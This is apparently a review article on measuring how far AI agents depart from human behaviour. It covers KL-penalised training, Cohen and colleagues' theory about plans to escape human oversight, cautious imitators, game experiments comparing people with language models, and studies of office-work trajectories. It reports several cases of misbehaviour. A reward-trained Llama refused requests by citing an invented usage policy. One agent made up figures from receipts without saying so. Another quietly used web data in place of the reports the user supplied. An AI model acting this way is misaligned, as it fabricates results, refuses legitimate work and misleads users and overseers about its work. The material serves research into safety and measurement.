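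Those networks predicted continuous movements, so language models may behave differently. Mixtral did assign some probability to silence, but silence is an easy pattern to continue. A plan to escape human oversight would involve many different steps, and a base model that couldn't have devised the plan would assign many of them low probability. If each of 100 decisions added 1 nat of divergence, the plan would add 100 nats in total, rather than a small amount once at the start. The ideal imitator avoids this repeated increase because some of its programs can work out the whole plan. A real base model would have to be able to predict the plan once it was under way, which is more plausible for today's models than for Mixtral.

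Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't confirm this part of the theory. Silence was probably the best strategy available, but that isn't what made it simple. In the published version (2025), they still describe current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

#### Later evidence

The paper says all leading language models are trained with a KL penalty, but that is no longer a safe assumption. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent developers leave the penalty out, and cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) left it out in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* because it didn't improve performance.

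In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using another language model's judgments as the reward. Llama learned to refuse requests, claim that they broke a usage policy it had invented, and then declare its own refusal appropriate. On a creative writing benchmark, it won about 90% of comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. This shows that reward can favour a formulaic response that few people would give to a request for a story. The training included no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have prevented this.

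In theory, the penalty preserves the base model's relative odds between any two answers with equal rewards, because the optimum follows the same exponential formula as KL-penalised search in games. Inhuman behaviour therefore becomes more likely relative to human behaviour only if it earns more reward, as silence did. A loophole that earns the same pass mark as an honest solution would not become more likely relative to that solution.

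Actual training can depart from this optimum. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) showed this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a tiny network that learned multiplication. Their checker accepted the right answer to each of 64 problems and also a wrong one. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each problem had its own acceptable wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one, the figure ended at 16%, with wide variation between runs. Tripling the size of the training steps made it rise by 60 percentage points on average. If larger models behave similarly, the inhuman habits most likely to grow are those that are rewarded everywhere, as silence was for the teacher.

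Errors in the reward can also make a KL penalty ineffective, even if the imitator has no errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, considered rewards that are occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. Suppose a flaw gives a score of a million to an answer that the base model writes once in 10^12 attempts. An agent that writes it once in 10,000 attempts gains 100 points on average, with a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.002 nats. The reward models they tested mostly didn't seem to have errors of this kind, and a pass-or-fail reward can't have them. Limiting the reward doesn't avoid the problem described by Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which already assumes a reward between 0 and 1.

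### An imitator that withholds probability

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the base model with a more cautious imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes one that uses several plausible models of a person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

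Suppose three models are equally plausible, and the first happens to be correct:

| | A | B | C | D | Asks a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (correct) | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0% | – |
| Model 2 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0% | – |
| Model 3 | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | 66.7% | 26.7% | 5% | 1.7% | – |
| Cautious imitator (minimum) | 60% | 20% | 5% | 0% | 15% |

An agent that always plays D has a KL divergence of only 4.1 nats from the ordinary imitator, but an infinite divergence from both the cautious imitator and people. As long as the correct model is among those considered, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so KL(agent‖cautious imitator) is at least as large as KL(agent‖people). An agent that stays close to the cautious imitator must therefore also stay close to people.

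The imitator needs less help as it learns. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent's assistant that chose among about half a million models of how its employer recommends restaurants. The assistant asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. About three-eighths of the steps involved a client's request, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of requests.

No one knows how to build a practical version for language models. One approximation is to train several models and use the lowest probability any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

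Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) developed a related method that works with existing models in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It draws an answer from one of several models and is more likely to accept it if the others also give it a high probability. After R failed attempts, it declines to answer. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the safest models in the group, whichever those are. For example, if the safest models write hidden vulnerabilities into code once in a million answers, the risk with R = 10 is at most one in 100,000. But even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long answer, and the method would then often decline to answer.

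*Correlated Proxies* (2024) keeps the reference policy but changes the penalty. It compares how often two policies reach each situation, using the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(agent‖base) = Σ q(a)² / p(a) − 1

An agent that always does something its base model does once in 22,026 times has a KL divergence of 10 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 22,025. In five test environments, chi-squared penalties tended to do as well as KL penalties or better. But a harsher penalty still depends on the base model's probabilities, so it can't correct them when the base model overestimates how often people do something.

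Caution also limits what an agent can achieve. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Cohen and colleagues' paper objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another pointed out that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit superhuman performance, though they expect it to allow moderately superhuman work.

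#### A better meter

That limitation matters much less for measurement, because measuring an agent doesn't restrict what it does. An ordinary imitator can make inhuman behaviour look familiar in new situations, which are where an agent is most likely to depart from human practice. A cautious imitator can only overstate the departure. In the table, always playing A scores 0.51 nats instead of the true 0.36, while always playing D scores infinity. The withheld 15% also shows how much the models disagree, and so where researchers most need to observe human behaviour.

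People would also look more unusual on this meter, averaging 0.91 nats instead of 0.75, so a human baseline is still necessary. Taking the lowest probability can't correct an error that all the models share. If they all learned from machine-written text that begins with "Okay", they would all overestimate how often people begin that way.

Another LessWrong reader suggested checking that an agent's output looks normal at every scale, from single tokens to a summary of all of it. In the teacher's transcript, each empty reply soon becomes easy to predict from the one before, but a summary of the transcript, in which the teacher ignores the student throughout, would probably still look strange.

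## People and language models in the same strategic games

Cohen and colleagues could only guess how often real teachers fall silent, because nobody had recorded teachers in the same situation. Simple strategic games avoid this problem because each player chooses from a fixed list of actions, and economists and psychologists have already recorded what people chose. Researchers can give language models the same rules and compare their choices directly with people's.

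### Rock-paper-scissors against predictable opponents

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared people and language models at repeated rock-paper-scissors. Each game had 300 rounds against one of 15 computer opponents. Seven followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats their own last move. The other eight tried to detect and exploit patterns in the player's moves. A player could beat any of the 15 by working out its pattern.

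The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made about 129,000 choices. Four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B) made 90,000 choices each in late 2025. The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually won about as often as these three models against opponents with fixed habits. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as games went on.

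#### Programs that predict each player

To study how players choose their moves, which win rates don't show, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly edit short programs and keeps the ones that score well. Each program uses the game so far to estimate the probability of the player's next move. The search rewarded accurate predictions and simple code. For each player, the researchers picked the simplest program whose score was within 0.005 of the best.

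The score is the typical probability that a program gives to the move the player made:

score = exp(−average surprisal)

Random guessing scores 1/3. The best programs predicted every player much better than that, and at least as well as a small neural network did.

The cross-prediction test then used each program to predict the other players. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable, scoring within 0.017 of the best. The human program predicted every language model worse than that model's own program did, and the models' programs predicted people worse than the human program did. These gaps were statistically significant, which shows they were consistent across games but not that they were large.

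The gap between two programs' scores measures departure much as excess surprisal under a chess predictor does. If an agent's own program scores 0.50 on its moves and the human program scores 0.45, the moves carry about 0.11 nats more surprisal under the human program. These programs are short enough to compare line by line, unlike a chess predictor, which is a large network and hard to read. Cross-prediction therefore measures the size of the departure and may also describe it.

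The measured gap is probably an underestimate. Before each test, Wang and colleagues readjusted the program's numerical settings, such as how fast it learns, to fit the new player. Suppose people repeat their last move 40% of the time and an agent does so 90% of the time, and both otherwise split evenly between the other two moves. One program with an adjustable tendency to repeat would fit both equally well, so the gap would be zero, even though KL(agent‖people) is 0.55 nats per move. Testing the program on the agent with the settings that fit people would capture this difference too.

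#### What the programs keep track of

All of the selected programs learn which moves have worked well and keep statistics on the opponent. They differ mainly in how detailed those statistics are.

| Player | Learned values for own moves | Opponent statistics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27 (each move, given both players' last moves) | 3 (how often the opponent plays each move) |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 (each move) | 3 (same as people) |
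| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 27 | 9 (how often each move follows each other move) |
| GPT 5.1 | 27 | 27 (how often each move follows each pair of moves) |

An opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move a third of the time, so the three statistics in the human program are no help in predicting its next move. Nine statistics are enough to show that paper always follows rock. The human program can still learn that scissors wins after the opponent has played rock, but it has to learn this separately for each of its own previous moves. Unlike the human program, the models' programs also learn from how the moves they didn't choose would have scored. Together these differences could explain why the stronger models found patterns sooner while people caught up later.

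Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose. Many other programs fitted almost as well, so some details may depend on which program they selected. They checked that most of the well-fitting programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro included some model of the opponent, but the main difference they report is in the size of that model.

The conditions also differed in a way that could produce this result. In every round, the language models received a written record of all earlier rounds and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw only the latest moves and outcome, and had to remember the rest. A person with a written record might track longer patterns too. Researchers could test this by giving people the record or by showing the models only the last round.

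The human program also models 411 people as a single player. If some of them tracked detailed patterns and others played almost at random, a simple program might fit their combined play best without describing many individuals well.

### Guessing what others will guess

In a game that economists call a beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, often two-thirds. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50, so 33 is a good guess. If they all reason this way, 22 is better, and repeating the reasoning leads towards 0.

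In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 16 versions of this game from earlier human experiments and collected 50 answers from each model for each version. In the version with students and a target of two-thirds of the average, people guessed 36.7 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini. Across the six versions with known human averages, the models' guesses differed significantly from people's in 93% of comparisons.

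Guessing lower than people isn't always better play. Two-thirds of the students' average is 24.5, so GPT-4o mini would often have come close to winning, while Llama would have lost badly. Llama was further from human practice partly because it overestimated how much its opponents would reason.

Larger models also guessed lower. In the same version of the game, an older family of Llama models averaged 53.0 with 1 billion parameters, 34.1 with 70 billion and 17.7 with 405 billion. The 70-billion model came close to the human average, but guesses in this family seem to fall past that average as the models grow, from nearly random to very low. A match at one size is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons as people do.

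With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose. In earlier experiments, about 10% of students and 37% of people at academic conferences chose 0. None of the models' 500 answers to the two-player versions explained why 0 is safe. Yet Llama averaged 0.9 when told that its opponent was from a conference audience, so it must usually have chosen 0 or a number close to it for some other reason, which a comparison of choices alone would not show.

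#### The effect of wording

Alekseenko and colleagues also reworded the instructions. In the two-thirds game with students, replacing words with synonyms raised GPT-4o mini's average guess from 22.2 to 33.5, although the rules hadn't changed. Its distance from the human average fell from 14.5 points to 3.2. When they presented the game as a television show, its average was 29.0. Most other models changed less, and guesses remained low overall.

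People may also be sensitive to wording, so a fair comparison would give each wording to both people and models. The original instructions also told the models that they had the same skills and education as their opponents, so it is hard to tell whether an answer shows how a model plays or how it predicts a student would play.

The models in this study faced only descriptions of players, not real ones. *BehaviorBench* (2026) instead scores models against records of human games. This shows whether the models anticipate what people do, which is different from whether they play like people.

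### Less variety than people

Alekseenko and colleagues compared averages, but human practice also includes how much choices vary. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared this variation between people and language models in an auction game. A seller sets a reserve price, the lowest acceptable price, before seeing the bids. If the highest bid reaches the reserve, the item sells for the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is greater. Otherwise the seller earns nothing. Forty people played 60 rounds each, and each language model played as 40 sellers with the same backgrounds as those people.

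| Seller | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Entropy of prices | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 5.08 bits | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 2.92 bits | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 2.96 bits | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 1.43 bits | 33.0 |

Raising 2 to the entropy in bits gives an effective number of options, as with openings in Go. People's prices were as varied as 34 equally common prices (2^5.08), compared with about eight for each Claude model and three for GPT-4o. Profits were almost the same, so comparing only profits would have missed nearly all of this difference.

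Individual people also varied their prices more than individual model sellers did, so the human variety in the combined figures for all 40 sellers did not come only from people each sticking to a different price. Three-quarters of the people had an entropy above 2 bits, while individual model sellers rarely exceeded 1.2. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment, the models' prices correlated at over 0.99 with those from the first run.

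Feng and colleagues then gave each model the first 30 rounds of one person's game and asked it to continue in the same way. They compared prices by Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. The average distance between the model's prices and the person's remaining prices fell from about 0.62 to 0.31. Two random samples of 30 from the same distribution can differ by about 0.2 on average, so 0.31 is a closer match than it may seem. Comparing each person's later prices with their earlier ones would provide a human baseline.

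The same pattern appeared in a task where players decide how many newspapers to order before they know how many they will sell. The models ordered close to the most profitable quantity round after round, while people's orders varied widely.

### How equal averages can hide different strategies

Suppose pairs of players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. The table shows three populations that all cooperate half the time.

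| Population | Average cooperation | Each player's cooperation | After the partner cooperates | After the partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half always cooperate, half never do, paired at random | 50% | 0% or 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 50% | About 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone copies the partner's last move, and one of each pair starts by cooperating | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

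The range of individual rates separates the population of fixed players from the coin tossers, but telling the coin tossers from the copiers requires looking at how players respond to one another. The difference would matter if their partners began to defect every time, because the copiers would stop cooperating after one round while the coin tossers would carry on as before.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on all three levels. The game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators earn 7 points each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns nothing. Hundreds of players were connected in a network, and each chose one action per round that applied to all their neighbours. The network was either a grid,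 where everyone had four neighbours, or an uneven network, where players had between 2 and 16. In some games, the neighbours changed every round.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested nine open-weight models and used Llama 4 for the rest of the study because it came closest to the average human cooperation rate on the grid. Some of its agreement with human averages is therefore due to this selection. The table gives average cooperation rates, with the standard deviation across individuals in brackets.

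| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Llama broadly followed the pattern of the human games, in which cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Its averages were 4 to 9 points away from people's, and in three of the four cases its agents were much more alike than people were. The exception was the uneven network with fixed neighbours, where the agents may have varied more because they held different positions in the network, since they all used the same model.

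Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also calculated the Wasserstein distance between the groups, which is the average amount individual cooperation rates would have to change to turn one group's distribution into the other's. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the distance was 9.1 percentage points, exactly the difference between the averages, so Llama's agents differed from people mainly by cooperating less. On the grid with changing neighbours, it was 13.6 points, although the averages differed by only 5.4. Agents that all cooperated with the same probability, set to the human average, would have been slightly closer to people there, at 12.5 points.

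Llama also responded to its neighbours differently from people. On the fixed grid, its probability of cooperating again after a cooperative move typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points, given the same behaviour by neighbours. After Llama defected, its probability of cooperating changed with its neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction to people's.

Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the group more varied and usually brought its range of cooperation rates closer to the human one. It also reduced the 40-point error, but only to about 26 points. Adding noise can therefore make a group of agents look more human without giving the agents human strategies.

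### Centaur as a general predictor of people

Each of these comparisons needed human data from the same game. A model that could predict people's choices in any task would remove that requirement, much as human-move predictors do for new chess positions. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known attempt at such a model.

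Researchers compiled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. The table gives the average surprisal of people's responses, in nats. Psychologists designed the specialised models for particular kinds of task.

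| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options, after training on two or more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

For new people, a reduction of 0.14 nats means Centaur typically assigned the observed choice a probability about 15% higher than Llama did. Centaur also beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them.

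In one test, Centaur took the place of participants who had to predict either people's choices in four economic games or those of an artificial agent. It was right 64% of the time about people and 35% about the agent, and human participants had shown a similar difference. Accounts of Centaur often cite the 64% figure, which Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* wrongly describes as accuracy across a series of experiments.

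#### Predicting a choice and simulating a person

In most of these tests, Centaur predicted a person's next choice from that person's real earlier choices. Simulating a whole session is harder, because the model must continue from its own choices and its errors can accumulate. Binz and colleagues tried this in three kinds of experiment. In one, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. In another, its simulated players showed the same mix of learning strategies as people, a kind of variety that the models in the auction and Prisoner's Dilemma studies lacked.

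In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on both prediction and simulation and concluded that it isn't yet a reliable substitute for human participants. Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's (University of Bristol, *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*). According to O'Grady (2025), critics pointed out that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed.

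Researchers also disagree about what accurate prediction shows. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether reproducing people's choices is evidence that a model thinks as they do.

This dispute matters less for measuring departure than for psychology, because a reference policy needs only the right probabilities. A predictor that captured how often people repeat their last choice, but not why, could still give those probabilities in familiar tasks. But there would be little reason to trust it in a new task where the cause of the repetition was absent. The problem with digits is more direct, because if Centaur assigns a high probability to superhuman recall, an agent with that ability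 will appear to act like a person.

#### How it compares with chess predictors

Centaur was trained on much less data than a chess predictor and has to cover a far wider range of situations. One of the original Maia networks was trained on 12 million games, more than the number of individual choices in Psych-101. The later dataset used in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* has over three times as many participants as Psych-101, but is still small compared with online chess datasets.

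Centaur also has no equivalent of a chess rating, so researchers can't reliably set it to predict an experienced accountant or a first-year programmer. Psych-101 contains little information about individual differences, and its participants come mostly from Western, educated and wealthy populations. Binz and colleagues plan to add details such as age and personality.

Centaur is already a plausible reference policy for laboratory tasks that resemble those in Psych-101, provided that researchers also score real participants. An agent's ordinary work is much further from Centaur's training data. Psych-101 consists largely of experiments on learning and decision-making, and players in each of the strategic games in this section make only one kind of simple choice, such as a move, a number or a price. If an agent differed from people mainly in accepting losses now for a large gain much later,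 as in Brinkmann and colleagues' network puzzle, rock-paper-scissors would be unlikely to reveal the difference. Psych-101 also limits each person's session to about 32,768 tokens, and an agent that works for several hours can easily produce a longer record.

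## People and AI agents doing the same office work

Office work has no short list of moves that everyone chooses from, as the strategic games do. Two people charting last year's sales may open different programs and press different keys, yet do much the same job. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared people with AI agents on this kind of work. They turned recordings of each worker's screen into named steps, then counted how many steps matched.

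They set 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records, drafting a job description and designing a company's landing page. For each task they hired three freelancers with relevant experience, who could use any software, including AI tools. Four agents also attempted every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. This produced 48 human and 64 agent trajectories.

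### From clicks to named steps

A recorder logged each freelancer's mouse and keyboard actions and took screenshots. The average session had 5,831 actions, or 981 after Wang and colleagues merged runs of key presses and scrolls. Agents averaged 34, partly because an agent can write an entire file in one action. Comparing the actions one by one would therefore have been almost meaningless.

The software first cuts a recording wherever many pixels change between one screenshot and the next. This catches a switch from a browser to a spreadsheet, but it also cuts when someone zooms in. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, therefore merges neighbouring segments that belong together. It then labels each segment with its goal and groups small goals into larger ones until one goal covers the whole task. For example, adjusting column widths, making a header bold and adding borders all become part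 of formatting a data sheet.

To compare two trajectories, the same model pairs up steps that serve the same purpose, and the researchers correct the pairs by hand. This gives two numbers:

share matched = matched steps in both trajectories / all steps in both trajectories

share in order = matched steps that keep their order / all matched steps

Suppose a person takes ten steps, an agent takes six, and five of the agent's steps match five of the person's. Then 10 of the 16 total steps match, or 62.5%. If the agent instead follows the person's first four steps exactly and then gets stuck, 8 of 14 steps match, or about 57%. Stopping early therefore counts as a departure, even if every step the agent took matched the person's.

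### The same plan with different tools

At the top level, people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, in the same order 99.8% of the time. People who worked without AI shared 84.0% of their steps with one another, so by this measure agents differed from people only slightly more than people differed from each other.

The 83.0% is the average across the five kinds of work. It seems to leave out agents that got stuck, because the average over all pairs of people and agents was only 74.6%. Agents that reached the end of a task had an 84.4% match with people working without AI.

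Wang and colleagues then compared the smaller steps within the matched steps. The results at this level depended heavily on whether the person had written programs to do the work.

| Agent | Match with people who programmed | Match with people who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-4o | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.6% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Manus | 30.0% | 10.0% |
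| Average | 34.9% | 7.1% |

Agents wrote code 93.8% of the time, even to make slides and logos. The exceptions were OpenHands agents that got stuck looking for files before the main work began. People were more likely to use Excel, PowerPoint or the design tool Figma. All four agents were closer to the people who programmed than to those who didn't, but the 34.9% average depends heavily on OpenHands with GPT-4o and would be 26.5% without it.

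The same recordings can therefore yield a human-likeness score of 83%, 35% or 7%, depending on the size of the steps and the people chosen for comparison. None of these is the true figure, and an author who reports only one has in effect decided whether the choice of tools counts as part of human practice.

The low figures also lack a human-to-human baseline, because Wang and colleagues don't report how well people matched each other at this level. Someone who cleans data in Excel probably shares few small steps with someone who does it in Python. If two such people also matched at about 7%, the agents would be no further from human practice than people are from one another.

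The instructions may explain much of the high figures. Any worker, human or AI, who has to clean some data, analyse it and then present it will usually do those things in that order. Wang and colleagues tested their results against a chance level of 50%, which they assumed rather than measured. A better comparison would be a list of steps that a language model wrote from the instructions alone. If that list also matched people at 80%, we would learn very little from the agents' 83.0%.

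Design tasks gave the workers more freedom, and the match fell to 72.1%, not significantly above the assumed chance level. People browsed templates and moved elements around a canvas, while agents mostly wrote code.

### Invented figures under a correct step name

One task required workers to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. People found this trivial, but an agent that couldn't read the images made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this, even in its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that step names in such cases often just repeated the user's instruction. For example, a step in which the agent invented five entries was named "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed". A person who had read the receipts could easily have a step with the same name, and the two steps would match.

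The researchers' quality check wasn't designed to catch this. They had Claude judge whether the actions in each step fitted its name, and 95.6% of the agents' steps passed. But they told Claude to pass any step that attempted to make progress towards its goal, and any step with no recorded actions. They also couldn't see the exact actions of ChatGPT Agent or Manus, so they inferred them from the agents' written thoughts and screenshots. If one of these agents misdescribed its work, the error could carry over into the record used to check it.

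In another case, a user supplied company reports, but the agent had trouble extracting numbers from them and searched the web for reports instead. The description "Collect figures from the company reports" would fit both what the agent did and what the user wanted. The reports were public, so the substitution may have done no damage, but it could have been serious if the files had been private.

The results by kind of work also suggest that how closely the steps match is a poor guide to whether people or agents did them properly. The success rates below include credit for intermediate checkpoints.

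| Kind of work | Steps shared by people and agents | People's success rate | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 90.0% | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Computation | 88.0% | 71.5% | 49.3% |
| Data analysis | 84.5% | 82.3% | 52.1% |
| Writing | 80.3% | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| Design | 72.1% | 91.7% | 60.6% |

In engineering, agents shared more steps with people than in any other category of work, but succeeded least often. Five categories are too few to establish a trend, and many engineering failures were mundane, such as being unable to launch a server. Still, sharing many steps with people doesn't mean that an agent's work was sound.

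Matching large steps hides the fact that the agent invented its numbers, and matching smaller steps would not fully solve the problem. A comparison of individual actions would show that the person opened each bill and typed in its total, while the agent wrote five entries straight into a script. But that difference would be hard to find among hundreds of harmless ones, many of them due to the agent using Python where the person used Excel. The difference is serious because the agent's numbers didn't come from the bills, and neither level of matching checks where numbers come from.

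### When people use AI too

Workers used AI tools in 24.5% of the human workflows, or about 12 of the 48. Three-quarters of these workers used AI for particular steps, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas. Their workflows still matched those of people without AI at 76.8%, and they worked 24.3% faster. The others handed over whole tasks and then spent their time reviewing and debugging the output. Their workflows matched those of people without AI at only 40.3%, and they worked 17.7% slower.

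That last group contained only about three workflows, so its figures are very rough. Wang and colleagues also suggest that these workers may have been less skilled to begin with, which could explain part of the difference.

People who delegated to AI had workflows much less like those of independent people than the agents' workflows were. If this pattern holds, an agent could score as typically human against one group of professionals and as very unusual against another, even though both groups are doing their jobs normally.

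Human practice at work is changing, as it did in Go, and the change has gone further in software. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined tasks that developers had assigned to Copilot, a coding agent. No human intervened in 58% of the resulting pull requests (proposals to change a project's code). Of those that developers then accepted, 62% contained no additional code changes by the developer. Researchers studying how people write software therefore need to know which AI tools a project's developers used, and for which parts of the work, before they treat its recent history as a record of human practice.

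### How reliable the matching is

With three people per task, there are only three pairs of people to compare, and one unusual worker affects two of them. Averages over all 16 tasks are steadier than the figures for writing and design, which had two tasks each. The low match in design comes from one landing page and one logo.

The method also relies on a single language model, Claude, to name the steps, judge the names and propose the matches. If Claude tended to describe different activities in the same words, it would probably also match them and approve the descriptions. Human checks reduce this risk. People's judgments of whether actions fitted their step names agreed with Claude's at a kappa of 0.637, and the researchers corrected the matches themselves. But they don't report how often two people would agree on which steps match.

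A later study by some of the same researchers, *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives reason for caution about the step-naming software. They applied it to 38 recorded human sessions from the original study. The language model GPT-5.5 judged 30.3% of the step descriptions accurate, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged 68.6% accurate. In the original check, 92.8% of human steps had passed.

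These percentages aren't directly comparable because Jiang and colleagues used a different model to write the descriptions, asked a different question about them, and were testing the software as a rival to their own method. But the two judges read the same descriptions and still differed by 38 points, so a positive rating from one model is weak evidence that step names are right.

Jiang and colleagues also found that people corrected errors in 89% of the sessions, searched around in 87% and backtracked or revised their work in 53%. A simple list of steps is poorly suited to recording what a person tried and then undid. If agents rarely undo their work, comparing them with people by matching such lists will make them look more human than they are.

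### Later comparisons on the desktop

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed sets of labels instead of free-form step names. The lowest level has eight kinds of input, such as a click or a key press. The second level records what each input did, the third sorts stretches of work into 14 methods, such as "open" and "edit", and the top level gives the goal. Because the method labels for people and agents come from the same set, no model is needed to judge whether two differently worded steps mean the same thing.

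The recordings came from *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026), in which eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people did everyday tasks in Windows. The later study used 30 of those tasks for its comparison. One agent used a mouse and keyboard, and another used a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud and takes keyboard commands.

One of its measures, pattern similarity, counts each label and each run of two or three labels, then compares the counts for two trajectories on a scale from 0 to 100.

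| Level | Sighted people with one another | Mouse agent with sighted people | Blind people with one another | Screen-reader agent with blind people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 86.2 | 42.8 | 93.8 | 88.7 |
| Methods | 76.8 | 73.5 | 71.4 | 70.7 |

The mouse agent's results follow the same pattern as the earlier office study, this time with a human baseline for both inputs and methods. Its inputs were only half as similar to people's as people's were to each other, but its methods were 96% as similar.

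A small set of labels can make an agent look similar to people even at the input level, which is the finest. The screen-reader agent looks close to people at this level, but nearly everything it and the blind participants did falls under two labels, key press and shortcut. The agent used 102 different keys and shortcuts, while the eight participants used 225. Some of that difference is due to comparing one agent with eight people.

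Method labels are also coarse. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of the 16 people and two agents had produced a recording. It identified the agents' recordings 83.3% of the time with labels for what each input did, but 20.0% of the time with method labels, which also sharply reduced its accuracy on people's recordings. Agents and people look alike at this level partly because method labels make all the participants look alike. Sighted and blind people scored 72.5 when compared with each other, almost the same as the mouse agent scored when compared with sighted people.

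Agents differed from people mainly in what they left out. They made fewer corrections and often skipped side goals such as looking for help or closing spare windows. Uninterrupted typing made up 27.1% of the mouse agent's activity, compared with 10.4% of sighted people's. The labels for methods matched a human annotator's on 79.5% of actions, and most of the disagreements were about where one method ended and the next began, so small differences between scores mean little. The labels also don't record whether a number typed into a spreadsheet is true, so this measurement method would probably miss invented figures too.

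### Terminals, websites and code

Much of the gap in the office study came from agents writing programs. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that option in *Beyond Task Completion*. Six experienced users and an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Pro did 84 tasks in text-based applications, such as file managers, using only the keyboard.

The similarity score for two sequences of keys is their edit distance, rescaled so that identical sequences score 100. The agent scored 34.1 with people, and people scored 28.6 with one another, so even at the level of single keys the agent was about as close to people as they were to each other. This suggests that much of the departure at lower levels in the office study depended on which tools the agents could use.

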